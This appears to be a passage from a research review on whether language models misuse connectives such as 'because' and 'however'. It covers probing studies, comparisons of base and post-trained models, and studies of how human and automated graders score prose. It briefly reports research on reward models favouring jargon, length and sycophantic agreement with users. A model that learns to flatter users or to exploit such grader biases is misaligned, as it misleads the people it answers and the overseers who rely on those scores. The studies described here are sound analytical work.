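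This task is difficult partly because several answers may be reasonable. "The match was off. The pitch had frozen" can be joined with "because", "since" or "as". Two people who tried 30 English examples of each task did better than every model on every task, but their scores were also lowest on this one.

The labelling task has a similar problem. GPT-5's most common confusion was labelling a cause as an explanation, which it did 222 times. The annotators count "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" as a cause and "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before" as an explanation. The distinction is real and close to Sweetser's, but a model that confuses the two has still recognised that one clause is a reason for the other. The low scores therefore overstate how often GPT-5 missed a relation, and they came from simple prompts.

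### Finding the parts that respond to "so" and "but"

Either explanation could account for a wrong answer, so some researchers have looked inside the models. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) examines GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. The prompt gives two endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", followed by the beginning of a sentence, either "Bob is hungry, so" or "Bob is hungry, but". The model has to pick the ending that fits.

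To find out which parts of the model make the difference, the researchers run it on both versions and record its internal values. They then repeat the "but" run while replacing the values on some connections with those from the "so" run. If the model now prefers the canteen trip, those connections carry the effect of "so". The measure of success is:

faithfulness = preference for the "so" ending after the replacement / preference for it in the normal "so" run

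A faithfulness of 100% means that the replaced connections fully restore the model's normal preference. For most relations, about 0.2% of the connections were enough to reach around 90%. The same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. Connections used for a different language task, working out who receives a beer in a story about John and Mary, levelled off at about 50%. The connections found for the relations with PDTB examples also worked well on examples from RST and a third scheme.

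Even a small, old model can therefore have a specific mechanism through which a connective changes what comes next. However, Miao and Kan had first trained GPT-2 on the same kind of task, which may have created some of that mechanism, and the trained model still chose the right ending only about 80% of the time. One of the two endings also always fit, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model when neither does, as when the only choice after "Bob is hungry, so" is between two remarks about the colour of the canteen.

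### When internal states and answers disagree

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can represent a problem without reporting it. The study used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from an earlier experiment on human readers. The stories in each pair differ in one passage. For example, Mary is a vegetarian in one version, so her later order of a cheeseburger is odd. In the other version, the order is worded identically, but nothing conflicts with it.

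The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell the two versions apart. They tested it on stories it had not seen, once at the end of the critical sentence and once at the end of the story. They also asked the models themselves about the stories' coherence, using 30 variations of the prompt. The last two models in the table write a reasoning trace before they answer:

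| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

In every model, the probe at the critical sentence did better than the model's own answers. The models also gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it clashed with the story. Yet Qwen2.5 7B's average coherence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 6.63 for the coherent stories and 6.61 for the incoherent ones.

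Reasoning did not close the gap, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B was less accurate than the ordinary Llama of the same size. Qwen3-8B separated the stories better than Qwen2.5 7B in its average ratings (6.17 against 5.00), but it is also a newer model, and its accuracy was only slightly higher. Its reasoning traces also included false alarms, such as describing a man's extra workouts before and after his walks as a bit odd.

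We would expect this pattern if models represented the fault but didn't use it, though the comparison favours the probe. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and specified which sentence it should examine, while the models had to find the problem unaided. A person might also miss a contradiction in a story but spot it at once when someone pointed to the sentence.

de Langis and colleagues raise a further doubt, which is that the probe may detect unexpected events, not incoherent ones. Good stories are full of unexpected events, and so are good explanations. "The match was off because a swan had nested on the penalty spot" is surprising, but its "because" is perfectly sound. A probe for surprise might flag it and pass a dull sentence with a bad reason. Testing this would require stories that are unexpected but coherent, which the study didn't include.

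The lower scores at the end of the story are also ambiguous. The models may have lost the information by then, or the information may have stayed at the earlier position, where a later step could still retrieve it. In either case, a question asked right after the doubtful sentence might get a better answer than one asked at the end.

The study shows that a poor rating from a model is weak evidence about what the model represents. Most of the faults in these stories are closer to contradictions than to unsupported connectives, so the study doesn't establish that the same gap between ratings and representations exists for a bad "because". It also tested only open models from 2024 and 2025, so its results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

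### How a repeated word can hide the problem

A Dutch study from 2026 gives one reason why a fault might go undetected. "Again" implies something about the earlier text, much as "because" implies a relation between its two clauses. If Megan ate a pear yesterday, it is wrong to write that today she "again" ate an apple. Human readers sometimes miss this mistake if an apple has appeared elsewhere in the story, which psychologists call a coherence illusion.

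Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, looked for the illusion in ten language models trained on Dutch text. They measured the surprisal of "apple" after "again". Surprisal, like the penalty used in training, is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high when the model gives the word a low probability.

The main experiment had 36 stories in four versions each, and the models ranked the versions in the same order:

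| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Megan again ate an apple" | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | Coherent | Lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | Coherent | Second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | Incoherent | Second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | Incoherent | Highest |

The last two versions are equally incoherent, but mentioning an apple that Megan did *not* eat made the faulty continuation more probable. Other research has found that language models give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, relevant or not. Repeated words are one source of rhetorical coherence, and here they partly compensated for the missing relation.

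The two middle rows are more encouraging. Both versions mention one apple and one pear, but the incoherent version mentions the apple more recently, which should make "apple" easier to predict. The models still gave "apple" a higher surprisal there, so they were responding to what Megan had eaten and not just to which words had appeared. But in a similar experiment with "too", the models trained mainly on Dutch hardly distinguished between these two versions.

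The researchers also trained a probe to identify which of the four versions a small Dutch model had processed. The probe was right 71.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This figure is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of 40 rounds of training, chosen by performance on the test stories. Most of the probe's mistakes confused a coherent version with the illusion. The researchers then switched off 25 of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words. Surprisal changed in every version except the one with two pears, so the same heads seem to handle both real and illusory links.

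The models represented the relation, but it was only one of several influences, and a repeated word could offset part of its effect, so neither explanation fits these results on its own. Takmaz and colleagues found that surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the critical words, so people may have a similar weakness. Models and the people who check them could be particularly likely to miss an unsupported "because" when the second clause repeats words from the first.

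### Nonsense that has a point

A model that rejected every odd connective would make the opposite mistake, because some are odd on purpose. The absurd "so" in "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise" makes fun of people who express their politics by buying souvenirs. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, collected more than 1,200 texts in six languages, including jokes of this kind, ordinary proverbs and plain nonsense, and tested whether models could identify the jokes and explain them.

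The seven models in the main comparison identified the jokes with 57.8% (Llama 3 8B) to 81.7% (DeepSeek-V3) accuracy. They chose the right explanation of a joke from five options 77% to 87% of the time. In a harder version that included "none of the above" as an answer, accuracy fell to between 1.7% and 26.8%. Most of these scores are worse than random guessing. The most likely reason is that the right answer was often "none of the above", and the models chose a plausible explanation instead.

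That would resemble excessive charity in a human reader. Someone who accepts any interpretation that sounds sensible will also find a reason for the café's blue cups. But the weakness shrank quickly as model size increased. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy on the harder version with English prompts rose from 6.0% for the model with 4 billion weights to 45.8% for the one with 14 billion.

Wang and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1, and most of the models they tested were small or cheap, so their results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

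### A proof with a checker

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of it that he had guided the company's model Claude in producing. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

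Finding a proof like this requires repeatedly working out which of a vast number of true statements bear on the next one. A system that couldn't tell a reason from an irrelevant remark would almost certainly have failed. A general inability to connect statements therefore can't explain bad connectives in the strongest models' prose, whatever was wrong with the small models of 2021 or 2025.

But Claude had a program to check its proof, and essay writers have no equivalent. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean is built around a small trusted program, the kernel, which has to accept every proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the kernel went through all 175,187 files of the proof without rejecting anything. Because the finished files contain only steps that pass, they don't show how many bad steps Claude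 tried, or how many would have remained without the checks.

Mathematical papers in ordinary prose don't have this protection. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three papers out of several hundred hardly suggests that the unchecked papers are generally bad, but a sign error is the sort of slip that can survive in a fluent argument and that Lean's kernel would catch.

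A kernel also checks less than a good editor would. It checks that each step follows from its premises, but it accepts irrelevant ones, such as the four-pound fare in the ferry example. It can't determine whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that a person has to read the theorem statement to judge that. In this case, the checkers could compare the statement with a version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

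Nobody has checked a formal version of the sentence "Visitors stay longer because the building dates from 1911". A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably explain what is wrong with that sentence if asked, but usually nobody asks when the model is writing about a library.

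## Base models, post-trained models and human writers compared

If post-training makes unsupported connectives more common, a base model and its post-trained version should differ in how they use words such as "because" and "however". Researchers have compared such pairs in two ways. Some run both models over the same text and see where their predictions differ. Others count features in text that each model writes, usually alongside human writing.

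### Where the next word changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured what they call token-distribution shift. They had Llama 2 Chat, a post-trained model, answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model, Llama 2, the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token among all possible tokens. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

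Suppose a chat model writes "However" after the sentence "Solar panels are cheap to run." That position is shifted if the base model, given the same sentence, ranks "They", "The" and "Once" above "However".

On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The unshifted tokens included most of the facts. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model would mostly have chosen the same words for the dog's name, weight and length. The shifted tokens were often stylistic words such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", and they were most common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model to sound like an assistant.

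These models are now old, but the result is still a useful clue because it shows that post-training changes where a model writes "However". It doesn't show whether a contrast followed, though there is some reason to think one usually did. After "However", the base model's predictions for the next words mostly matched the chat model's, and the base model had learned what follows "However" largely from human writing. Lin and colleagues also group the word with "sorry" and "Instead" as tokens that steer an answer away from harmful or inaccurate content, and a refusal does contrast with the request before it. Still, the two models' predictions could match as easily on a weak contrast as on a good one.

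A small share of shifted positions can include many connectives. Writer B in the earlier example used 18 connectives per 1,000 words. Post-training shifted 78 positions in every 1,000 tokens, so it could have changed all of those connectives, with about 60 positions left for greetings and warnings.

Comparing ranks can also miss a change. If post-training raises the probability of "so" from 55% to 95%, "so" ranks first before and after, and the position counts as unshifted. But a model that samples words according to their probabilities will now write "so" there much more often.

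### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Later work compares different kinds of post-training. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, trained models on reasoning problems, some by imitation of worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, and then applied Lin and colleagues' method to both:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
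| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Imitation shifted many words that belong to the training material, such as "requested", "algorithm" and "grid". Reinforcement learning shifted few words, among them "count", "sum" and "determined". None of the examples Zhang and colleagues give is a connective. However, at least one of their starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had already been trained to imitate another model's reasoning, which may have changed its use of connectives before the comparison began.

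*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) starts from a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It replaces ranks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

JS = ½ KL(base, average) + ½ KL(trained, average)

KL is the same divergence that PDD uses, and "average" is the midpoint between the two models' probabilities. JS is 0 if the models assign identical probabilities and 0.69 if they share no possible tokens. If "so" rises from 55% to 95% and "but" has the remaining probability in both models, JS is 0.12. The team treats anything above 0.1 as a large change, so JS would detect the shift that the ranking missed.

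The team tried two recipes for verifiable-reward training and tested the results on competition mathematics. Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under one recipe and more than 98% under the other. Imitation training changed many more positions. However, *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant of reinforcement learning that departs from the base model at far more positions than these two recipes did.

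When the Qwen team put a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, they recovered the accuracy gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed those gains. By the same logic, one misplaced "therefore" could lead the rest of an answer in the wrong direction.

Both studies suggest that imitation changes a model's wording more than rewards for correct answers do. But both used reasoning and mathematics problems, and neither isolated the effect of preference tuning, so they don't show how training a model to please raters affects its use of connectives in ordinary prose.

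A shift at a connective may also be harmless, because a model that switches from "so" to "therefore" still signals the same relation. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gave a model contrasting information about the answer to a problem and recorded which tokens became more or less probable. The large changes were mostly in words easily swapped for others, including "But", "So" and "Therefore". With one kind of information, 80 of the 100 tokens that most often became more probable were also among the 100 that most often became less probable.

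A model can learn a word without learning when to use it. In a reasoning trace, "wait" normally signals that the model is about to reconsider. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a small set of traces pick up words like "wait", but that these words then correspond less closely to confident changes of answer. This resembles using "however" without a contrast to support it, and counting how often the word appears would not reveal the problem.

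### Base models write more like people

Studies of text generated by the models have found large differences in style. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared its continuation with the human writer's. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. A program counted occurrences of 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to tell genres apart.

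The base models used the features about as often as the human writers did. The post-trained models used participle clauses at two to five times the human rate. They also used more nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

Participle clauses, like the earlier one about the museum and the town's love of the sea, can signal a relation without a connective, so a model that writes several times as many has more chances to signal a relation that isn't there. Many participle clauses are sound, though. One of the paper's examples from GPT-4o is "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Dancing around a ring is a reasonable way to avoid being hit. The study gives some reason to think that post-training raises C, the number of connectives and similar constructions per 1,000 words, but no evidence about U, the share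 that are unsupported.

Reinhart and colleagues also noticed that several words that GPT-4o overuses, such as "tapestry" and "intricate", suggest a complex relation between things. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate. They think such words may indicate a tendency towards grand but hollow summaries, which would have rhetorical coherence without much propositional coherence. Word counts are only weak evidence of this, because they also include literal uses, such as references to woven tapestries.

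Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with British texts and more models. They reduced Biber's features to six scales, one of which runs from narrative to non-narrative writing. Human writers also change style a little from one half of a text to the next, so the researchers scaled each model's difference accordingly:

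score on a scale = average difference from the human text / standard error of the difference between the two human halves

They squared the six scores, added them and took the square root to get one overall score. The best model in English was the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, whose texts differed from human texts about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well.

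A text can have the wrong style and still have sound connectives. One of the openings came from a memoir whose author used to say "hope so" almost as an apology in advance. GPT-4.5 continued it with many adjectives and described real hope this way: "It's not apologetic; instead, it is brave, grounding, life-giving." The construction is familiar from chatbots, but the memoir supports the correction because it had just described hope as a kind of apology. A style benchmark penalizes the passage, but a checker applying the missing-premise test should accept the "instead".

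Milička and colleagues scored Czech texts on eight scales, one of which measures cohesion. Most models' continuations scored as more cohesive than the human originals. This fits the suspicion that models overproduce signs of connection, but it doesn't show that post-training is the cause, because the researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech for comparison.

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured the perplexity of base and post-trained models on existing text, including web pages, books and code. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. It was 9.9 for the smaller Llama 2 base model and 13.9 for its chat version. For OLMo 2, another open model, it rose from 9.8 to 12.8 after post-training. Post-training therefore made both models worse at predicting the kind of writing they first learned from. Perplexity averages over every word, so connectives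 account for only a small part of these figures.

Other comparisons between models and people suggest that a model may use more cohesive ties of one kind and fewer of another, rather than simply more connectives. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates conjunctions with human scientific writing, and found that models often simplified them or replaced them with more complex connectives. The differences it measured were modest, together explaining about 6% of the variation between human and model texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns, which are also cohesive ties, in essays written with language models as in people's own.

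### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training is not the source of the typical AI style. Thirteen models each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts, on subjects such as remote work and cryptocurrency regulation. A program counted 24 features and compared their frequency with a large sample of human text:

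amplification ratio = rate in the model's text / rate in the human sample

A ratio of 1 means that the model uses a feature exactly as often as the human sample does. The thirteen models included four pairs of base and post-trained versions, with these average ratios:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
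| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the style more extreme. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs and four pairs are too few to settle the question. Even if all four had risen, a test that counts only the direction of each change would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Mistral pair is also not a clean comparison, because it uses version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the post-trained one.

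The averages mostly reflect formatting. The post-trained OLMo model used headings at about 2,097 times the human rate, and headings alone account for roughly 90 of its 104.6 points. Across the thirteen models, headings, bullet points and numbered lists account for 98.4% of the variation in the overall score. A large change in the use of connectives could leave that score almost unchanged.

Few of the 24 features are connectives. The program counted "However" at the start of a sentence, "That being said", and a group of five formal words that includes "consequently" and "nevertheless". It did not count "because", "so", "but" or "therefore". The formal words appeared at 80% of the human rate on average, and "That being said" at 7%.

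Mahapatra's table puts "However" at 332% of the human rate. That is an increase of 232%, although the paper's text gives it as "+332%". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has the highest figure of any model, at about 8 times the human rate. This is one good piece of evidence that a base model can overuse "However" without any post-training.

### Why the studies disagree

The prompts explain part of the disagreement. Reinhart and colleagues and Milička and colleagues gave the base models 500 words of human prose, which more or less gave them a style to continue. Mahapatra's models got only a bare instruction, such as to write a detailed analysis of remote work. A base model continues that instruction as if it were the start of a document, perhaps an exam paper or a page of sample essays, and such documents use "However" often. Base models may write much more like humans when the prompt includes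 a passage of human prose to continue.

Prompts affect post-trained models too. Milička and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a short instruction to continue the text, and with the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With the long instructions, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short instruction. They gave the short instruction only to the post-trained models, since base models don't need it, so the instruction may account for some of the difference between the two groups.

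The human samples also differ. Reinhart and colleagues compared each continuation with the next 500 words by the same writer, which keeps the genre and subject roughly constant. Mahapatra compared most models with the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes computer code. A human essay would also contain more sentences beginning with "However" than a typical page of the Pile. Mahapatra calls this context shift and treats it as a main cause of the high ratios. Human essays on the same 15 subjects would have been a better baseline.

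Newer base models may also have been trained on much chatbot prose. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because it is a base model from before AI text spread widely. They can't rule out that later base models, such as Llama's, were trained on the output of other language models. Mahapatra found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into", a phrase many people associate with ChatGPT, at 178 times the human rate. If base models already reproduce patterns from post-trained models, comparing the two will understate the original effect of post-training.

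The evidence suggests that post-training affects style in general. Reinhart and colleagues used thousands of matched texts and a sensible baseline, and Milička and colleagues got a similar result with different models and texts. There is little evidence about connectives in particular, and it is mixed.

### Rhetorical devices and shows of doubt

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to measure something closer to empty rhetoric. The study covers 225 argumentative texts, of which experts wrote 75, non-experts wrote 75, and four post-trained models from 2025 and 2026 wrote the rest. A language model labelled each text for rhetorical devices and for two kinds of uncertainty. Genuine markers limit a claim or point to evidence, as "may" and "some studies suggest" do. "Performed hesitancy" sounds uncertain without making clear what is in doubt, for instance by remarking that a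 question is complex. Bakhshi combines the three counts into a score for form-meaning divergence:

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

A text with 0.2 devices, 0.1 performed markers and 0.25 genuine markers per sentence scores 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.016. These were the averages:

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
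| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

A tricolon is a run of three parallel phrases, such as "quick, cheap and easy to clean". The models used nearly twice as many per text as the experts, but their texts were also longer. Per sentence, they used about 1.7 times as many. The models used fewer than half as many rhetorical questions as the experts, so they weren't more rhetorical in every way.

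The divergence score may largely repeat the result for performed hesitancy. Performed hesitancy was twice as common in the models' texts as in the experts', and the divergence score was 1.9 times as high. Because of the 1 in the score's denominator, the difference in genuine markers between experts and non-experts changes the score by only about 8%.

That result has its own problem, because the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, which would make the true gap even larger. But it could just as well have increased performed hesitancy, since a model that has to show uncertainty may add sentences that merely mention it. The prompt may also explain why 24% of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% of the experts'. Bakhshi did not formally check the labels against human annotators'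 labels.

More importantly, the score doesn't test whether one clause is relevant to the next. "The bridge closed, so its paint is blue" scores 0 because it has no tricolon and no show of doubt. A careful argument with one tricolon and one remark about complexity scores higher. Bakhshi's system divides each text into claims, grounds and other parts of an argument, which is a useful first step, but it doesn't check whether the grounds support the claim. The study also includes no base models. It is evidence that some post-trained models have a recognisable rhetorical style, but it doesn't establish where that style comes from or whether it makes their reasoning worse.

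### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have counted unsupported connectives at different stages of training. OLMo 2's developers have released versions of it from several stages of post-training, so a researcher could run the connective check on each. The comparison would be fair only if the texts were otherwise as similar as possible.

The texts compared should be on the same topic, because some subjects need more explanation than others and a checker will make more mistakes on technical ones. Length matters even when the study reports rates per 1,000 words, because post-training has its largest effect near the start of an answer. The researcher should therefore compare the same stretch of each text. Base models also sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. In Reinhart and colleagues' study, one text by a Llama 3 base model contained the name "Deborah" 308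 times. Dropping such texts would make the base model look better than it is, and keeping them would distort its rates, so the study should set a rule for handling them in advance and report how many texts it affects.

The models also need the same prefix, meaning the text they see before they start to write. A human-written opening works well for essays and stories, but people mostly use chatbots to answer questions, and a base model may respond to a question with more questions. Lin and colleagues addressed this by putting three example answers in the base model's prompt, and the strongest base models then answered about as well as some post-trained ones. A base model will probably copy the connectives in the examples too, so a study should repeat the test with several sets of examples in different styles.

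Sampling can make two models appear to differ when they don't. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Suppose a model's next token has a 95% chance of leading to a good reason and a 5% chance of leading to a bad one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the chance of the bad reason to about 1.5%. Using the same temperature for the base and post-trained models doesn't solve the problem, because post-training can make a model more confident, as *Sparse but Critical* reports for imitation training. The base model would then pick less probable tokens more often at the same temperature, and might give more bad reasons only because of that. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style, but they note that it can noticeably affect meaning. A study should therefore report results at several temperatures.

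To measure U separately from C, a researcher could give both models the same prefix, ending with the connective, such as "Visitors stay longer than they used to, because", and have them finish the sentence. If 5% of one model's reasons and 10% of the other's were unsupported, and the checker made no mistakes, the gap would reach two standard errors with 220 such prompts for each model. This takes far less work than checking whole essays. But it would miss cases where a model writing freely uses "because" when there is no reason to give. Post-training could well affect those cases most, so the study would also need some free writing.

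The people checking the connectives should not know which model wrote each passage, but this is hard to ensure. A program using Biber's features could typically tell a given post-trained model's writing from a person's with 93% to 98% accuracy, and experienced readers may notice some of the same signs. A checker who thinks a chatbot wrote a passage may be quicker to reject its use of "because". Removing headings and lists would help, as would showing the checker only the two clauses and the context needed to judge them.

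## What human and machine graders reward

Preference tuning trains a model to produce text that its graders (people, reward models or LLM judges) score highly. If this tuning makes unsupported connectives more common, one possible reason is that graders score text higher for sounding connected, with little regard for what the connectives join. Researchers can test this without training a model by changing the surface of a text, while keeping its sense the same or making it worse, and checking whether the score rises.

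### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence about people is much older than chatbots. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had experimenters ask people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason and some said they were in a rush. Others said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. These are the shares who agreed:

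| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, and was useless when it was large.

Each of the small-request groups had only about 15 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were less willing to help with a small request when the reason was something the person asking could control, which suggests they were paying attention to the reason.

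The photocopier excuse also makes more sense than the "because" in the library passage, since needing copies is a reason to use a photocopier, though not to use it before somebody else. An unrelated reason, such as "because my cups are blue", would have been a harder test. Doing a stranger a favour is also different from grading their prose, since a person may notice that an excuse is empty and step aside anyway. The experiment shows that an empty "because" can help someone get a small favour, but not that it would get them a better mark.

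### Trained and untrained readers

Readers do sometimes give better marks to more elaborate writing, but it depends on the reader. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 60 people and 60 post-trained models write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated 431 of the stories as experts, as did three LLM judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4). Another 96 people without such experience rated 273 of them. These are the average ratings for creativity, out of 5:

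| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from six automatic measures of the stories. Two of the measures account for most of the disagreement. A positive coefficient means that ratings rose with the measure when the other five stayed the same:

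| Raters | Number of different words | Difference from other stories on the same three words |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Non-experts | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| LLM judges | 0.42 | −0.58 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that linguistic complexity drives the ratings of non-experts and LLM judges, while experts attend to semantic complexity. Both terms are broader than what the study measured. Its linguistic measures include the number of different words, which depends heavily on a story's length, and grammatical complexity, which had no detectable effect on any group's ratings. Its semantic measure is how unusual a story is, so an unusual story full of bad reasons could score well.

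The coefficients may also partly reflect who wrote the stories. The models' stories were longer and more alike than the human ones, and the analysis didn't include authorship as a separate factor. If the experts disliked the models' stories for some other reason, the coefficients could look much the same. The experts did correctly identify whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time.

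The non-experts were right 81% of the time about whether a model had written a story. When they explained how they had spotted the models' stories, they used descriptions such as "wordy", "gibberish" and "hard to read", but as a group they still rated those stories as more creative.

Paid graders may be instructed to judge surface features of a text. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun describes interviewing a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Sun reports that the evaluator's tasks included counting exclamation marks to assess tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality". A grader who follows such a rule will give a text the same mark whether or not the reason after a "because" supports the claim before it. This is one person's account, so it doesn't establish how common such rules are.

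Sun thinks better instructions could solve this problem. In a 2023 study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, writing experts drew up 14 criteria for short stories, one of which asks whether a story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Asking whether a turn is appropriate is close to asking whether one event gives a reason for the next. Sun reports high agreement among the human experts and LLM judges who applied the criteria, but Ismayilzada and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that LLM judges are unreliable. Agreement among judges can't show that they are reliable, because they may all make the same mistake.

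### Changing one feature at a time

The stories differed in many ways at once. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating what graders respond to. They studied five features that chatbots are known for:

| Feature | What the rewritten answer has more of |
|---|---|
| Length | Words |
| Structure | Lists |
| Jargon | Technical terms |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user |
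| Vagueness | Broad claims in place of a few specific ones |

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, because any general effect of rewriting, such as making the text smoother, should affect both. In one example of jargon, a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure becomes a claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

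Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided which was better. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize the results with two rates:

skew = pairs in which the grader prefers the version with the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the grader and the human majority disagree / all pairs

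The second rate is necessary because two graders can have the same skew and still disagree on every pair. Suppose people prefer the jargon version in the first 50 pairs and the plain version in the other 50, while a model does the reverse. Both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Their miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with people, averaged 39.4% over the five features and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the models' choices on jargon had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, given how often each preferred jargon. The models' scores on the jargon pairs therefore contained no useful information about which version people liked.

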